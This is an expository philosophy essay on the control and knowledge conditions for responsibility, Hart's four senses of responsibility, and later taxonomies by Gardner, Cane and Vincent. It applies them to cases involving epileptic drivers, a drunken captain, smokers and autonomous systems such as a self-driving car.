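# The control condition for moral and legal responsibility, Hart's senses of responsibility, and artificial agents

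## What it means to make responsibility depend on control

To call someone morally responsible for an event, in the sense most philosophers discuss, is to say that other people could fairly praise or blame them for it. Many philosophers and lawyers add the control condition, which holds that a person is responsible for something only if it was suitably under that person's control. This condition underlies everyday pleas such as "I was pushed" and much of criminal law. Some philosophers reject it and blame people for attitudes they never chose, and the law sometimes makes people pay for accidents they could not have prevented. The condition was developed for human beings acting for themselves, and people now dispute whether anyone can apply it when an AI system selects the action and nobody foresaw what it would select.

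### Two drivers

Two drivers each hit a pedestrian and injure him badly. One driver had lost consciousness in her first epileptic seizure, which nothing in her history could have warned her about. The other was reading messages on his phone. Both caused an injury, perhaps the same one, but nearly everyone blames only the driver who was reading.

A case very similar to the first happened in Italy in March 2018. *An Emblematical Case of First Access in Epilepsy While Driving* (Sanavio, Bolcato and Aprile, 2020) describes a 49-year-old woman who blacked out at the wheel and seriously injured a pedestrian. Tests found no alcohol or drugs. Doctors diagnosed epilepsy from recordings of her brain activity. Her earlier medical records, from several operations and a childbirth, had given no reason to suspect it, and although her mother often fainted, that was little warning. She escaped liability.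 Sanavio, Bolcato and Aprile argue that any driver in her position should, because the Italian penal code does not punish acts due to unforeseeable circumstances.

English practice gives a fair idea of how the law would treat the second driver. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic*, its guidance to prosecutors in England and Wales, lists reading text messages as something that may amount to dangerous driving, provided the driver was avoidably and dangerously distracted. A brief distraction by a phone may count only as careless driving. Under the guidance, an injury or death does not by itself turn a collision into careless driving, so the harm common to both drivers' cases does not show whether either was at fault.

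The first driver's responsibility depends on what she knew as well as what she could control. Suppose doctors had diagnosed her epilepsy a year earlier and told her to stop driving. She would have had just as little control during the seizure, but most people would blame her for getting into the car at all, and the Crown Prosecution Service treats driving with a condition that the driver knows to be dangerously impairing as possible dangerous driving.

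### The conditions for blame

Philosophers have turned judgements like these into a list of conditions for moral responsibility. Porter's (2021) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives four. The person must be a moral agent, roughly someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must also have been a cause of the outcome, have had control, and have known what they were doing. The driver with the seizure meets only the first two conditions. The driver with the phone did not see the pedestrian either, so he meets the knowledge condition only because it includes what a person should have known.

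Some lists of conditions are shorter, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), which has only control and knowledge. The lists differ mostly in what each author takes for granted. The encyclopedia entry is about when a person is responsible for an action, so the agent is already assumed and there is no separate outcome to connect to her.

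Of the conditions on the list, the causal condition has the weakest claim to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of an assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird. He has killed nobody, but people still blame him for trying. A causal link is needed when the blame is for an outcome. Even then, Porter requires only that the person be one factor among others, since parents can be responsible for mischief caused mainly by their young child.

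The control and knowledge conditions on the list go back to the third book of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which opens with the discussion that Standard Ebooks prints as *The Will*. Aristotle observes that people praise and blame what is voluntary, and that an act is involuntary if someone does it under compulsion or through ignorance. Under compulsion, the cause lies outside the person and he contributes nothing, as when a whirlwind carries him off. The relevant ignorance is of particulars, as when a man takes his son for an enemy, or sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. A voluntary act is therefore one "originated by the doer with knowledge of the particular circumstances of the act".

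Aristotle's two conditions do not quite match the modern list. He thinks it absurd to deny that children and animals act voluntarily, yet few people would blame a toddler or a dog as they blame the driver with the phone, so moral agency is still needed as a separate requirement. His whirlwind example also doesn't fit the first driver exactly, because a seizure starts inside the body. To cover her, "outside" has to mean outside her power to choose.

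It is harder to say how much control is enough. Nobody has complete control, because every action depends on things the agent never controlled, beginning, as Porter points out, with having been born. Requiring complete control would excuse everyone for everything, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that even the ordinary requirement, applied consistently, threatens to shrink the area of real agency to nothing. The control condition therefore includes the word "suitably", which theories of control try to replace with something more exact. Some philosophers, including George Sher and Angela Smith, drop the condition and hold that people can be to blame for things outside their control. On such views, it is enough that the conduct reflects the person's own judgements about what matters. Philosophers who take this position can still excuse the driver with the seizure, since her collision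 reflected no judgement of hers.

### What a person has to know

The knowledge condition is now usually called the *epistemic condition*. It requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing or risking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an accident in a gym. John presses a button on the wall that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be to blame, it seems that he had to be aware of what he was doing, which he was not if he mistook the button for a light switch. He also had to be aware that the act was wrong, or at least of the features that made it wrong, and that someone might get hurt. Some philosophers add that he must have believed he could do something else.

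"Knowledge" is too strong a word for what responsibility requires. In Gideon Rosen's example, Dorfman buys arsenic to poison his wife from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. He believes he has bought arsenic but has no good grounds for believing it, so he does not strictly know it. It is arsenic, his wife dies, and he is as much to blame as if he had known.

Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when someone "should have known". If a sign above the button warned that it started the treadmill, and John never looked, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him. Michael Zimmerman and Rosen argue that it is his fault only if, at some earlier point, he knowingly did wrong in leaving himself ignorant. People who overlook signs seldom do so knowing it is wrong, so the argument, if it works, excuses many ordinary wrongdoers. Philosophers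 who find this too lenient point to a babysitter who forgets about an infant's allergy and feeds the infant the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though she never thought of the allergy.

Philosophers also disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that an event of just the kind that occurred could follow, so John would have to have believed that Mary might break an arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini require only something more general, such as the thought that somebody might get hurt. The two standards will rarely lead to different verdicts about accidents in a gym, but they often will when machines behave in ways that surprise their makers.

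Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as distinct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists several, including Alfred Mele and Neil Levy, who make knowledge a part of control. Their view has some plausibility, since it is odd to say that John controlled the treadmill when he thought he was turning on a light. Still, a person can have one without the other. John moved his finger exactly as he wanted but didn't know what he was turning on, while a driver skidding on ice may see what is coming and be unable to steer.

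### Justification, excuse and exemption

People who face blame have different kinds of reply, and only some of them deny that a condition was met.

- A justification is a claim that the act was right or permissible in the circumstances: a captain throws the cargo overboard in a storm to save the crew.
- An excuse concedes that something went wrong and denies the blame: the driver hit the pedestrian because she had lost consciousness.
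- An exemption concerns the agent and not the particular act: the culprit is three years old.

The captain had control and knew what he was doing, so a justification leaves the whole list of conditions standing. The line between excuse and exemption comes from P. F. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), although the two names are Gary Watson's. Strawson noticed that "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" ask the injured party to drop their resentment over this one injury, while going on treating the agent as a responsible adult. "He's only a child" asks for more. It invites people to stop seeing the agent as someone to resent at all, and to think instead of managing or training him. (Strawson's first group also takes in "It was the only way", which in many cases is a justification.)

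Porter matches these pleas to her conditions, so that lack of control or knowledge excuses and lack of moral agency exempts. She also counts lack of causal involvement as an exemption, which she notes is her own addition to Watson. It fits poorly in that category, because someone who was nowhere near the road that day can deny any part in the event without denying a capacity. The line between excuses and exemptions is also not always sharp. Sanavio and colleagues defend the Italian driver by arguing both that her seizure was unforeseeable, which is an excuse, and that she could not understand or will anything while it lasted, which is closer to a brief exemption.

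### Duties, blame and the law

"Responsible" can also refer to a duty about what happens in the future. Before a ship sails, its captain is responsible for its safety in this sense, and may later be responsible for a wreck in the sense of being to blame for it. Both drivers had the same duty to watch the road, but only one is to blame for failing in it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart sorted such uses of the word into four senses.

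A morally responsible person can be praised or blamed, and a legally responsible person can face sanctions ranging from compensation to prison. The two kinds of responsibility often agree, as they do on murder, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* also shows how they differ. The law punishes attempted murder differently from murder, though the intention may be identical. Under strict liability, people are legally responsible even for harm they could not have prevented.

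Having to pay for damage is different from being to blame for it, in morality as well as in law. A customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. She could hardly have avoided the risk except by staying out of the shop, and few would call her wicked or even careless. Yet many people think she should pay something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by a duty that everyone has, even before any accident, to make amends if certain risks of their actions come true. If that is right, the control condition might apply to blame but not to compensation.

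The law does not always follow that intuition. The Otago Daily Times' *Driver not at fault for crash caused by seizure* reports a claim before New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal against a man with epilepsy who had gone about 40 years without a seizure. He felt unwell, went to pull over and crashed, badly damaging a parked car. The car's owner, who was uninsured, asked for $25,000. The tribunal found neither man at fault and dismissed the claim, so the owner bore the loss.

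### The artificial agent and the people around it

An artificial agent is a made system that selects actions itself. The term could also cover companies, which are made and act too, but used without further comment it means an AI system. Porter calls such machines autonomous systems and says they can run without a person intervening, without a person continuously watching, and without explicit instructions for what they do. A system may have more of one of these kinds of independence than another. Her examples range from a guided missile to a research assistant that fetches and prints articles on a spoken command.

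One of them describes a third collision. Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car. To avoid a traffic jam, the car detours down a street where trees cast striped shadows on the road, and a small child runs out from behind parked cars. Because of the shadows, the sensors detect the child late. The car signals to Jacinta to take over, but too late for her to do so in time, and it hits and injures the child.

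The developer of a system builds it, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. Jacinta seems to be both deployer and user. In another of Porter's cases, set in a care home, different people hold these roles. Engineers develop a lifting robot with the help of physical therapists, and the manager, David, brings it into the home. A resident, Tom, shows it how he likes to be helped out of his chair. One day Tom expresses his preference in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside. The robot pulls too hard and too fast and wrenches his shoulders. Tom is both the user and the victim, and David, the deployer, chose the robot.

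Applying the list of conditions to both accidents gives the same awkward result. The car caused the injury and selected the route and speed. But on the usual view, which Porter shares for the systems of her day, the car is not a moral agent, so it is exempt, much as a small child is. The engineers and Jacinta are moral agents, but none of them was steering or foresaw what the shadows would do to the sensors. Porter sets the case up so that, arguably, nobody was negligent either, which means they seem to be excused. That leaves no one to blame, although a human driver who caused the same injury by failing to look would have been blameworthy. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

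In those last seconds Jacinta resembles the driver with the seizure. The cases differ in what happened earlier, because people decided to build a self-driving car and send it out on the road, whereas nobody decides to have a first seizure. Whether those people lacked foresight depends on the standard. No engineer pictured this child and these shadows, so they foresaw nothing relevant by Zimmerman's standard. But any of them could have said that such a car would eventually hit somebody, which may be enough foresight by Fischer and Tognazzini's standard.

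## Hart's four senses of responsibility

H. L. A. Hart published "Varieties of Responsibility" in the *Law Quarterly Review* in 1967 and reprinted it a year later in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. He had written about responsibility many times before, but according to *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014), a chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, this was the only essay in which he tried to sort out all the meanings of the word. He distinguished four: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility.

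The American philosopher Joel Feinberg compiled his own list of senses at about the same time, and arrived at ten or eleven. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks Feinberg could have cut the list to four or five, because many of his distinctions are only nuances of English. Feinberg also thought one sense, or one cluster of senses, was the key to understanding the rest, whereas Hart thought people could understand each sense separately, and that the links between them only explain how one word came to have so many uses.

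### The drunken captain

Hart begins with a story about a sea captain, X, that uses the word "responsible" as often as possible. X was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew (role). He got drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship and everyone on it (causal). He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions (capacity). He behaved irresponsibly throughout the voyage, and his career showed that he was not a responsible person (role, in Hart's view). He always insisted that unusually bad winter storms were responsible for the loss (causal). A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property (legal liability). He survived, and he is morally responsible for many deaths (moral liability).

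Someone who asks whether the captain was responsible could therefore be asking about his job, his drinking, his sanity or his guilt.

In Hart's definition, role-responsibility belongs to a person who occupies "a distinctive place or office in a social organization" with specific duties attached, either to look after other people or to further the organisation's aims. He uses the word "role" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role-responsibility. But he doesn't count every duty that comes with a role as a responsibility. A soldier whose officer tells him to present arms, or to pick up one piece of litter, has a duty as a soldier to do it, but people would not normally call it one of his responsibilities. Hart was not sure what distinguishes responsibilities from other duties. His best guess was that they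 are fairly complex or extensive and need care and attention over a long time.

Boxer sees little harm in calling every duty a responsibility, but she is more interested in what else passes Hart's test. Being a moral agent should count as a role by that test, because every normal adult has the lifelong job of making sure that her actions and character meet the demands of morality. This makes the category so wide that the word "role" hardly means anything. But it explains a use of "morally responsible for her actions" that Hart missed, in which the phrase means only that looking after her actions is her job.

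Animals, objects, omissions, states of affairs and storms can all be causally responsible for an outcome. The other three senses of responsibility do not apply to a storm, because it holds no office, cannot understand or decide anything, and cannot do wrong. When X says that the storms were responsible, he is naming an alternative cause, and if he is right, there may be no one to blame. An AI system can certainly be causally responsible, whatever else is true of it.

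People, too, can cause something without being to blame for it, as the driver with the seizure did. In *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*, Johnson gives a similar example of a driver who has a heart attack, fails to stop at a stop sign and causes an accident.

Hart also noticed that tense affects the meaning when the person is alive. "She was responsible for the fire" means that she caused it, while "she is responsible for the fire" means that she is responsible in the liability sense. The likely reason is that the causing ends with the fire, but she can be blamed or charged for as long as she lives. This is why Hart mentions that the captain is still alive before calling him morally responsible in the present tense. Once the captain is dead, people can say only that he "was" responsible, which could have either meaning.

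The test works only for responsibility for outcomes. In the same story, the captain "was responsible" for his passengers' safety and, the doctors thought, for his actions, and neither use is causal. Everyday English also doesn't always follow Hart's rule. Someone who says of a living man that he "was responsible for the fraud" is usually accusing him of more than causing it.

### Liability and capacity

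Liability-responsibility is the sense of responsibility that interests a court. As Gardner quotes Hart, a person is liability-responsible for a harm if they meet "a certain range of conditions" for liability to punishment or compensation, mostly psychological but some of them causal, "it being assumed that all other conditions are satisfied". Hart had once more or less equated this kind of responsibility with liability itself, but by 1967 he thought that view too simple.

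Because of the assumption at the end, someone can be liability-responsible without being liable. Suppose the captain's lawyers accept for the sake of argument that commanding a ship while drunk is a crime, and dispute only whether he was sane and whether his drinking sank the ship. They lose on both points, so he is responsible for the loss. If it then emerges that the statute never applied to ships of that kind, he is no longer liable to punishment, but he is still liability-responsible because the court's findings about his mind and his drinking still stand.

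In morality, the liability in question is usually blameworthiness, which is also distinct from responsibility. A person can say "I am responsible for that" after an accident and leave open whether she deserves blame, owes repairs or has merely lost the right to complain. Some writers use Hart's term differently. Johnson applies it to whoever must pay or explain, and Nicole Vincent, who later expanded the four senses to six, uses it for the burdens themselves.

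The doctors found that the captain had capacity-responsibility. Hart lists the capacities as "understanding, reasoning, and control of conduct". A person must be able to understand what the law or morality requires, reason about those requirements and reach a decision, and stick to that decision. Because these capacities are psychological characteristics and not a legal status, they can be impaired as well as missing, which is why lawyers speak of diminished responsibility. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, reduces them to a cognitive capacity to grasp what bears on an action and a volitional capacity to direct one's behaviour.

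Hart regarded these capacities as the most important criteria of moral liability-responsibility, and noted that most legal systems had been slow to recognise all of them. Legal excuses reflect the same idea. Hart observes in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that advanced legal systems do not generally punish someone for a serious crime if he was unconscious at the time or mistaken about what his movements would cause.

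### Where control fits

None of the four senses contains the whole control condition. Capacity-responsibility includes control of conduct, but this is only the ability to carry out one's decisions. A sober captain in the same storm could have had that ability in full and still have lost his ship. To control an outcome, a person must also be causally connected to it, so that what she does or fails to do affects whether it happens. That connection belongs to causal responsibility, which is not sufficient for control either, since a storm can be causally responsible for a shipwreck without controlling anything.

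Johnson's account of blame combines several of Hart's senses. She says people typically blame someone who had the relevant capacities, did something he was not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. This fits her example of a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a lock and lets a burglar in. Her other example is a driver, a normal adult, who has a heart attack, fails to stop at a stop sign as she was supposed to, and so causes a crash. The account excuses the driver, as it should, only if "capacity" means what she could do during the heart attack, not what she can do in general.

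Having the capacities at the right moment isn't enough for control over an outcome. The driver skidding on ice can decide to steer left, turn the wheel left, and still go straight on and hit someone. She has all of Hart's capacities and is a cause of the injury, but she controls only her hands, not the car. A user who gives an AI system a task can be in a similar position, because she fully controlled what she typed but may not have controlled what the system did next. Control over an outcome therefore requires the capacities, the causal connection, and also that the outcome depend to some extent on what the person decides, an element for which Hart has no separate name.

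Liability-responsibility does not always require control, even though its conditions are both psychological and causal. To call someone liability-responsible is to say only that she meets whatever conditions of that sort the law or morality sets, and lawmakers can leave control out, as they do when they impose strict liability. Role-responsibility concerns what a person ought to keep under control, whether or not she can. A ship's captain, for example, is as responsible for his passengers' safety in a hurricane as in a calm.

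Hart's scheme divides foresight in much the same way. It includes understanding among the capacities, but only as a general ability. John had that ability, but he didn't know what he was doing when he mistook the treadmill button for a light switch.

### The responsible person

Hart placed the "responsible person" under role-responsibility because he thought such a person takes her duties seriously, thinks about them and makes a real effort to fulfil them. Boxer argues that "responsible" has a separate sense here, which names a virtue. Part of her evidence is grammatical. People can say that a teacher is legally responsible for the children on a school trip, which describes her role, but they cannot praise her conscientiousness by calling her a "legally responsible" teacher. The two senses also have different opposites, since someone without the role is "not responsible" and someone without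 the virtue is "irresponsible". Only a person who already has a duty can be irresponsible about it, so a ship's passenger who sleeps through a storm is not irresponsible in the way a captain would be.

Boxer is right about the classification, and Vincent also treats this sense as separate, calling it virtue-responsibility. How to define it is less clear. Haydon and Duff explain it as being well placed to answer for one's actions. Boxer replies that this is a consequence of being a responsible person, not what makes someone responsible. She instead describes a responsible person as someone who has perfected her capacities to appreciate reasons and act on them. But a ship's officer might see exactly what needs doing, be able to do it easily, and not bother. He would have excellent capacities and still be irresponsible. Boxer could answer that nobody has perfected a capacity until he reliably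 uses it, but then she would be relying on Hart's idea of taking duties seriously after all.

### Being able to explain oneself

Gardner disagrees with Hart mainly about capacity-responsibility. He agrees that the term refers to an important ability, but he calls it *basic responsibility* and describes it differently, as the ability to explain oneself by giving a justification or an excuse, even a poor one. He contrasts it with *consequential responsibility*, a term he takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A person with consequential responsibility has to bear the unwelcome moral or legal consequences of a wrong, such as punishment, a duty to apologise or the loss of a right to compensation.

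Gardner replaces Hart's liability-responsibility with consequential responsibility. He finds the word "liability" too broad, because an insurer can be liable for storm damage when nobody has done anything wrong. He also finds it too narrow, because a wrongdoer may acquire a duty to repair the damage without anyone having a power to impose it.

Gardner uses "excuse" more narrowly than Strawson did. For Gardner, an excuse is an explanation by reasons, as in "I was wrong to hit him, but I had good reason to be so frightened." "I was pushed" isn't an excuse in this sense because it gives no reasons. In his example, A hits B, who falls and knocks C over. B's fall explains what happened to C, but B had no reasons for it, and a falling fridge would have had the same effect. In another version, the blow provokes B, who mistakes C for A and lashes out at him. Here B can explain himself, so he is responsible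 in Gardner's basic sense. The driver who had her first seizure at the wheel is like the falling B, since her seizure explains the collision but she had no reasons for causing it.

Gardner argues in *The Mark of Responsibility* that basic responsibility matters to people even when it makes no difference to the verdict. His evidence is a series of English cases from the early 1990s about women who had killed abusive partners. Two defences could each reduce murder to manslaughter. Diminished responsibility rested on psychiatric evidence, for instance that years of abuse had left the woman with "learned helplessness", and at least some of these women could have used it successfully. Campaigners pressed for provocation instead, although it was harder to prove because the defendant had to show that it was reasonable to become so angry. Gardner's explanation is that a rational person wants others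 to see her as someone who had reasons, and diminished responsibility would have denied the women that. The campaigners may also have wanted to change the law for later defendants, but his explanation shows why they wanted this particular change.

Hart thought that the capacities matter morally because morality, as people currently understand it, makes them conditions of blame. Gardner thinks they would matter even if all blame and punishment stopped. He argues that anyone who asks why she should use reasons is asking for a reason, and so has already accepted that she should use them. This is a good argument for acting on reasons but a weaker one for having to explain oneself to other people. Gardner connects the two by treating them as a single ability, which he finds in Aristotle's word *logos*, meaning both reason and speech. He accepts that basic responsibility for a crime then depends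 partly on the person's condition at the trial. This is odd, because if the captain had a stroke after the wreck and could no longer follow an argument, it might be wrong to try him, but he would seem no less responsible for the wreck.

The choice between Hart and Gardner also affects the control condition. Hart includes the ability to act on one's decisions among the basic capacities. Gardner requires much less. He holds that the falling B is basically responsible for failing to save C if some action, such as shouting a warning, would have saved C, whether or not B had the capacity or opportunity to shout. This is hard to reconcile with comparing B to a fridge, because there is nearly always some action that would have saved C if B could have taken it. If Gardner is right, control is at most a condition that particular moral or legal norms place on blame or punishment, and different norms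 may set different conditions.

Gardner's distinction is still useful, because people can answer for their conduct without being liable for it. *Roots of Responsibility* separates the two in a similar way. A man who says that he had a gun to his head has accounted for his conduct, and may escape punishment for that reason. Lawmakers can assign consequential responsibility to someone who did nothing, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong, but in Gardner's view they can only pretend that someone who lacks basic responsibility has it. A statute could require payment from an AI system's assets, but it could not give the system the ability to explain itself if the system lacked it.

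### Responsibility that comes with power

Hart and Gardner both give a central place to what goes on in a person's mind. In *Role Responsibility*, Cane (2016) argues that the role-responsibility of people in public institutions rests instead on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. A government minister, for example, may have to answer for what officials did in her name, just as she may take credit for it, and doing her best may not be enough. Cane thinks this also changes liability-responsibility, which he divides into attribution, accountability and liability. Roughly, these concern whose act something counts as, who must answer for it and who bears the sanction.

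The history of the word gives him some support, though a word's origin does not settle what it has to mean now. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "responsibility" became established in modern European languages only towards the end of the eighteenth century, in debates about representative government. People then wanted a government that was responsible to them, and were not asking about anybody's psychological capacities.

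Cane's argument threatens the control condition less than it seems to, because authority is often a form of control. The minister could not have stopped a clerk from making a particular mistake, but she could give orders, replace people and change how the office worked. A minister who took over yesterday had no such control over last year's mistake. She may still have to explain it to parliament and put it right, but few people would blame her for it. David, who brought the lifting robot into the care home, has a similar responsibility, although the home need not be a public institution. He could not have stopped the robot's arm in time, but he had the authority to decide whether the home used the robot.

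## Vincent's six concepts and how each depends on the others

Hart separated four senses of "responsible" but said little about how a judgement in one sense supports a judgement in another. People who argue about an accident usually want to work out what someone owes from what that person did, and a list of separate senses doesn't show how. Cane complained about this gap in 2002, and Nicole Vincent tried to fill it in her doctoral thesis, *Responsibility, Compensation and Accident Law Reform* (2006). She published the finished scheme as a chapter, *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2011).

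Four of the chapter's six concepts share their names with Hart's. The other two are virtue-responsibility, which Hart had placed under roles, and outcome-responsibility, the main addition. Calling a captain outcome-responsible for a wreck means that others can rightly ascribe it to her as hers to answer for. This goes beyond saying she was one of its causes, but it does not mean she owes anything. Vincent uses "liability-responsibility" for what the captain owes, such as paying, apologising or going to prison.

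The table below applies the six concepts to the driver who was reading messages on his phone. Its last column follows the diagram of Vincent's scheme in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, a chapter by the psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg.

| Concept | What it means for the driver | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-responsibility | He can understand the rules of the road and follow them | Nothing else in the scheme |
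| Causal responsibility | His driving was a cause of the injury | Capacity |
| Role-responsibility | He had a duty to watch the road | Capacity |
| Outcome-responsibility | The injury is his to answer for | Causal and role |
| Virtue-responsibility | He is, or is not, a conscientious person | Nothing else in the scheme |
| Liability-responsibility | He must pay, apologise or face punishment | Outcome and virtue |

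### What capacity contributes

Capacity bears on duties because it is unfair to expect people to do what they can't. *Responsibility: distinguishing virtue from capacity* (Vincent, 2009) gives the example of Jane, who is eight, and John, who is seventeen. John is older, so he has more duties, and his parents can blame him for more. Vincent doesn't think capacity settles what a person's duties are, though. Someone who has spent all his money on trinkets can no longer repay his debts, but he still ought to, because his incapacity is his own doing.

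The link from capacity to causal responsibility is less clear. By Vincent's definition, a drought can be causally responsible for a famine, and droughts have no capacities. Vincent's thesis states the link more exactly: capacity bears on whether what happened was the person's action at all. The driver who had her first seizure caused an injury, but in the way a falling branch might, because the movements of her body were not things she did. Lagnado and Gerstenberg instead understand the link in terms of skill, so that how far someone's action brings about a result may depend on how good they are at bringing it about. Vincent's earlier version is better for judging blame, because a clumsy person's movements are still that person's actions.

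Vincent also puts control under capacity. She argues against Neil Levy, who holds that we can tell whether someone was responsible for an act just by asking whether they exercised control over their bodily movements. She objects that this cannot explain why people excuse a small child but not a ship's captain who drinks himself into a stupor and wrecks his ship, since neither could have done better at the time. She thinks the difference is that it was still reasonable to expect the captain to do his job. Her objection isn't decisive, because Levy could answer that the captain had control when he started drinking, while the child never had it. But he would then have to give up the idea that what counts is control at the moment of the wreck, and he would need a reason to look back at the drinking rather than at some other earlier choice.

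### Why causing is not enough

Almost every accident has many causes. Under one common test, an event is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. In a car collision, the victim's decision to leave home that morning passes this test as easily as the other driver's inattention does, so causation alone does not single out either one.

Vincent answers that people pick out the cause that breached a duty. Suppose an inattentive driver hits a Rolls-Royce. Its owner could have avoided the damage by taking the tram to work, but he was entitled to drive, whereas the other driver had a duty to pay attention. The same applies to omissions. Suppose a man watches television while his young nephew drowns in the swimming pool. The boy's father could have prevented the death by not leaving him with his uncle, and a neighbour could have prevented it by standing guard at the pool, but people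 pick out the uncle because only he had promised to look after the boy.

A breach of just any duty won't do. A taxi driver runs a red light and hits a pedestrian who is crossing on green. It turns out that she was on her way to the cinema, having promised to meet a friend for dinner somewhere else, so she ought not to have been on that crossing either. Nobody would call her responsible for her injuries on that account, because avoiding taxis is not the reason for keeping promises about dinner. Vincent therefore arrives at four conditions. (The thesis still calls the result "causal responsibility"; it is close to what she later called outcome-responsibility.) A person P is responsible for an outcome O if and only if:

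1. P did some action A;
2. A was a condition of O, meaning roughly that O needed it;
3. P ought not to have done A; and
4. avoiding outcomes of O's kind is the reason P ought not to have done A.

"Action" here includes whatever the uncle was doing instead of watching the pool.

These conditions handle the driver skidding on ice better than simply asking whether she had control. She can't steer at the moment of the collision, but the conditions don't depend on that. If she drove too fast for the weather, she is answerable for the injury, because the point of slowing down on ice is to avoid sliding into people. If she drove carefully and the ice was invisible, she breached no duty and isn't answerable for it.

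The fourth condition involves foresight, since Vincent explains it by asking which outcomes an action makes too likely. The test concerns the purpose of the duty, so a driver who never thought about skidding can still meet it. The test also depends on how broadly one describes the "kind" of outcome, the same difficulty over which Zimmerman disagrees with Fischer and Tognazzini in the case of John and the treadmill.

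The conditions cover only wrongful acts, so they don't account for the passer-by who jumps into the pool and saves the nephew. She had no duty to be there and breached none, yet she is plainly responsible for the rescue, and people will praise her for it. This hardly matters for accidents, which were Vincent's subject, but to serve as a general account of outcome-responsibility, the scheme also needs a way to ascribe good outcomes to people.

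Lagnado and Gerstenberg use the scheme to study how people judge responsibility. Their example is a 2012 council election in Walton, Kentucky, in which Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied with 669 votes each. McDonald's wife, Katie, had not voted. She had been working extra hours and woke up about ten minutes before the polls closed, and he told her that one vote wouldn't matter. They measure her causal responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the other votes that would make hers decisive. For the tie, N is 0, so her score is 1. If he had lost by two votes, N would have been 1 and her score 1/2.

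They replace role-responsibility with how much people expected Katie's vote to matter beforehand. They argue that people would hold her more responsible for the same tie if everyone had expected a very close race. This fits Vincent's view that outcome-responsibility depends on something besides causation. It doesn't show that this other factor is a duty, because people can expect Katie's vote to matter without thinking that she had to cast it.

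### Where norms come in

Some questions in the scheme are about facts, such as whether the driver was looking at his phone, while others require a decision about what standard to apply. In a summary of the chapter on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher lists three points at which Vincent thinks people have to set norms: capacities, roles and liabilities.

People must decide which capacities bring duties and which incapacities excuse. Levy thinks we should excuse someone whose low serotonin leaves him with less self-control than most people have, whether or not he is above some threshold of capacity. No measurement, of serotonin or anything else, can show how much self-control people may demand of one another.

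Roles raise the same sort of question. If everyone knew that the uncle by the pool was unreliable, the father may have breached his own duty by leaving the boy with him. Whether he did depends on how carefully parents ought to choose who looks after their children. Norms for liability have to cover both what a person owes and how much. For example, if a driver badly injures a child, we need norms to decide whether it is enough for his insurer to pay the medical bills or whether he should become the child's carer for life.

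The list omits virtue, which is a little odd, because whether someone counts as conscientious also depends on a standard. People set that standard lower for an eight-year-old than for a ship's captain.

### A dispute about smokers

The scheme is also meant to help people settle disputes. They first identify which concept they disagree about, and then whether they disagree over a fact or a norm. Evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, but one about norms needs moral argument instead.

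One of the chapter's subjects is luck egalitarianism, the view that society should make up for disadvantages that come from bad luck but not, or not as readily, for those that people bring on themselves. Vincent, in *What Do You Mean I Should Take Responsibility for My Own Ill Health?* (2009), examines what this implies for smokers. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Vincent on the Responsibility-Liability Gap* (2012) gives an example. Ronald has smoked 40 cigarettes a day for most of his adult life and has lung cancer. Richard has cancer because a negligent employer exposed him to asbestos. The state can afford to treat only one of them. On Eric Rakowski's version, at least as its critic Elizabeth Anderson presents it, people have no claim to help with misfortunes they are responsible for. On Richard Arneson's version they have a weaker claim than others do, so both versions favor treating Richard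 over Ronald.

Critics often reply that tobacco is addictive, so Ronald is not fully responsible for his cancer. In Vincent's terms, this is a dispute about capacity, but she doubts that it is what divides the two sides. If Ronald could easily have stopped smoking, most of these critics would still object to turning him away, because they want the health service to look after even people who are responsible for their illness. Luck egalitarians already agree that it should look after people who aren't. The two sides could agree about addiction and still disagree about what should happen to Ronald, so their dispute is about liability.

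The argument from Ronald's smoking to his place in the queue has two gaps. The fact that he is outcome-responsible for his cancer does not by itself show that he owes anything, and if he does owe something, it does not follow that he must give up treatment. Vincent calls the premises that would fill these gaps *reactive norms*, meaning norms for how to treat people who are outcome-responsible for something. These norms need their own defence, perhaps from deterrence or from what people deserve, and different norms would have different results. For example, one norm might send people who had ruined their own health to compulsory cooking classes or a detoxification clinic, but give them the same medical care as everyone else.

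Going through the scheme in order also raises the question, which both sides neglect, of whether Ronald had a duty not to smoke. By Vincent's four conditions, he is responsible for his cancer only if he ought not to have smoked, and it isn't obvious whom he wronged. Perhaps he owed it to other patients not to use up a limited budget. A luck egalitarian would have to argue for that duty, or say that outcome-responsibility for harm to oneself doesn't require one. Vincent mostly grants, for the sake of argument, that some smokers are responsible for being ill.

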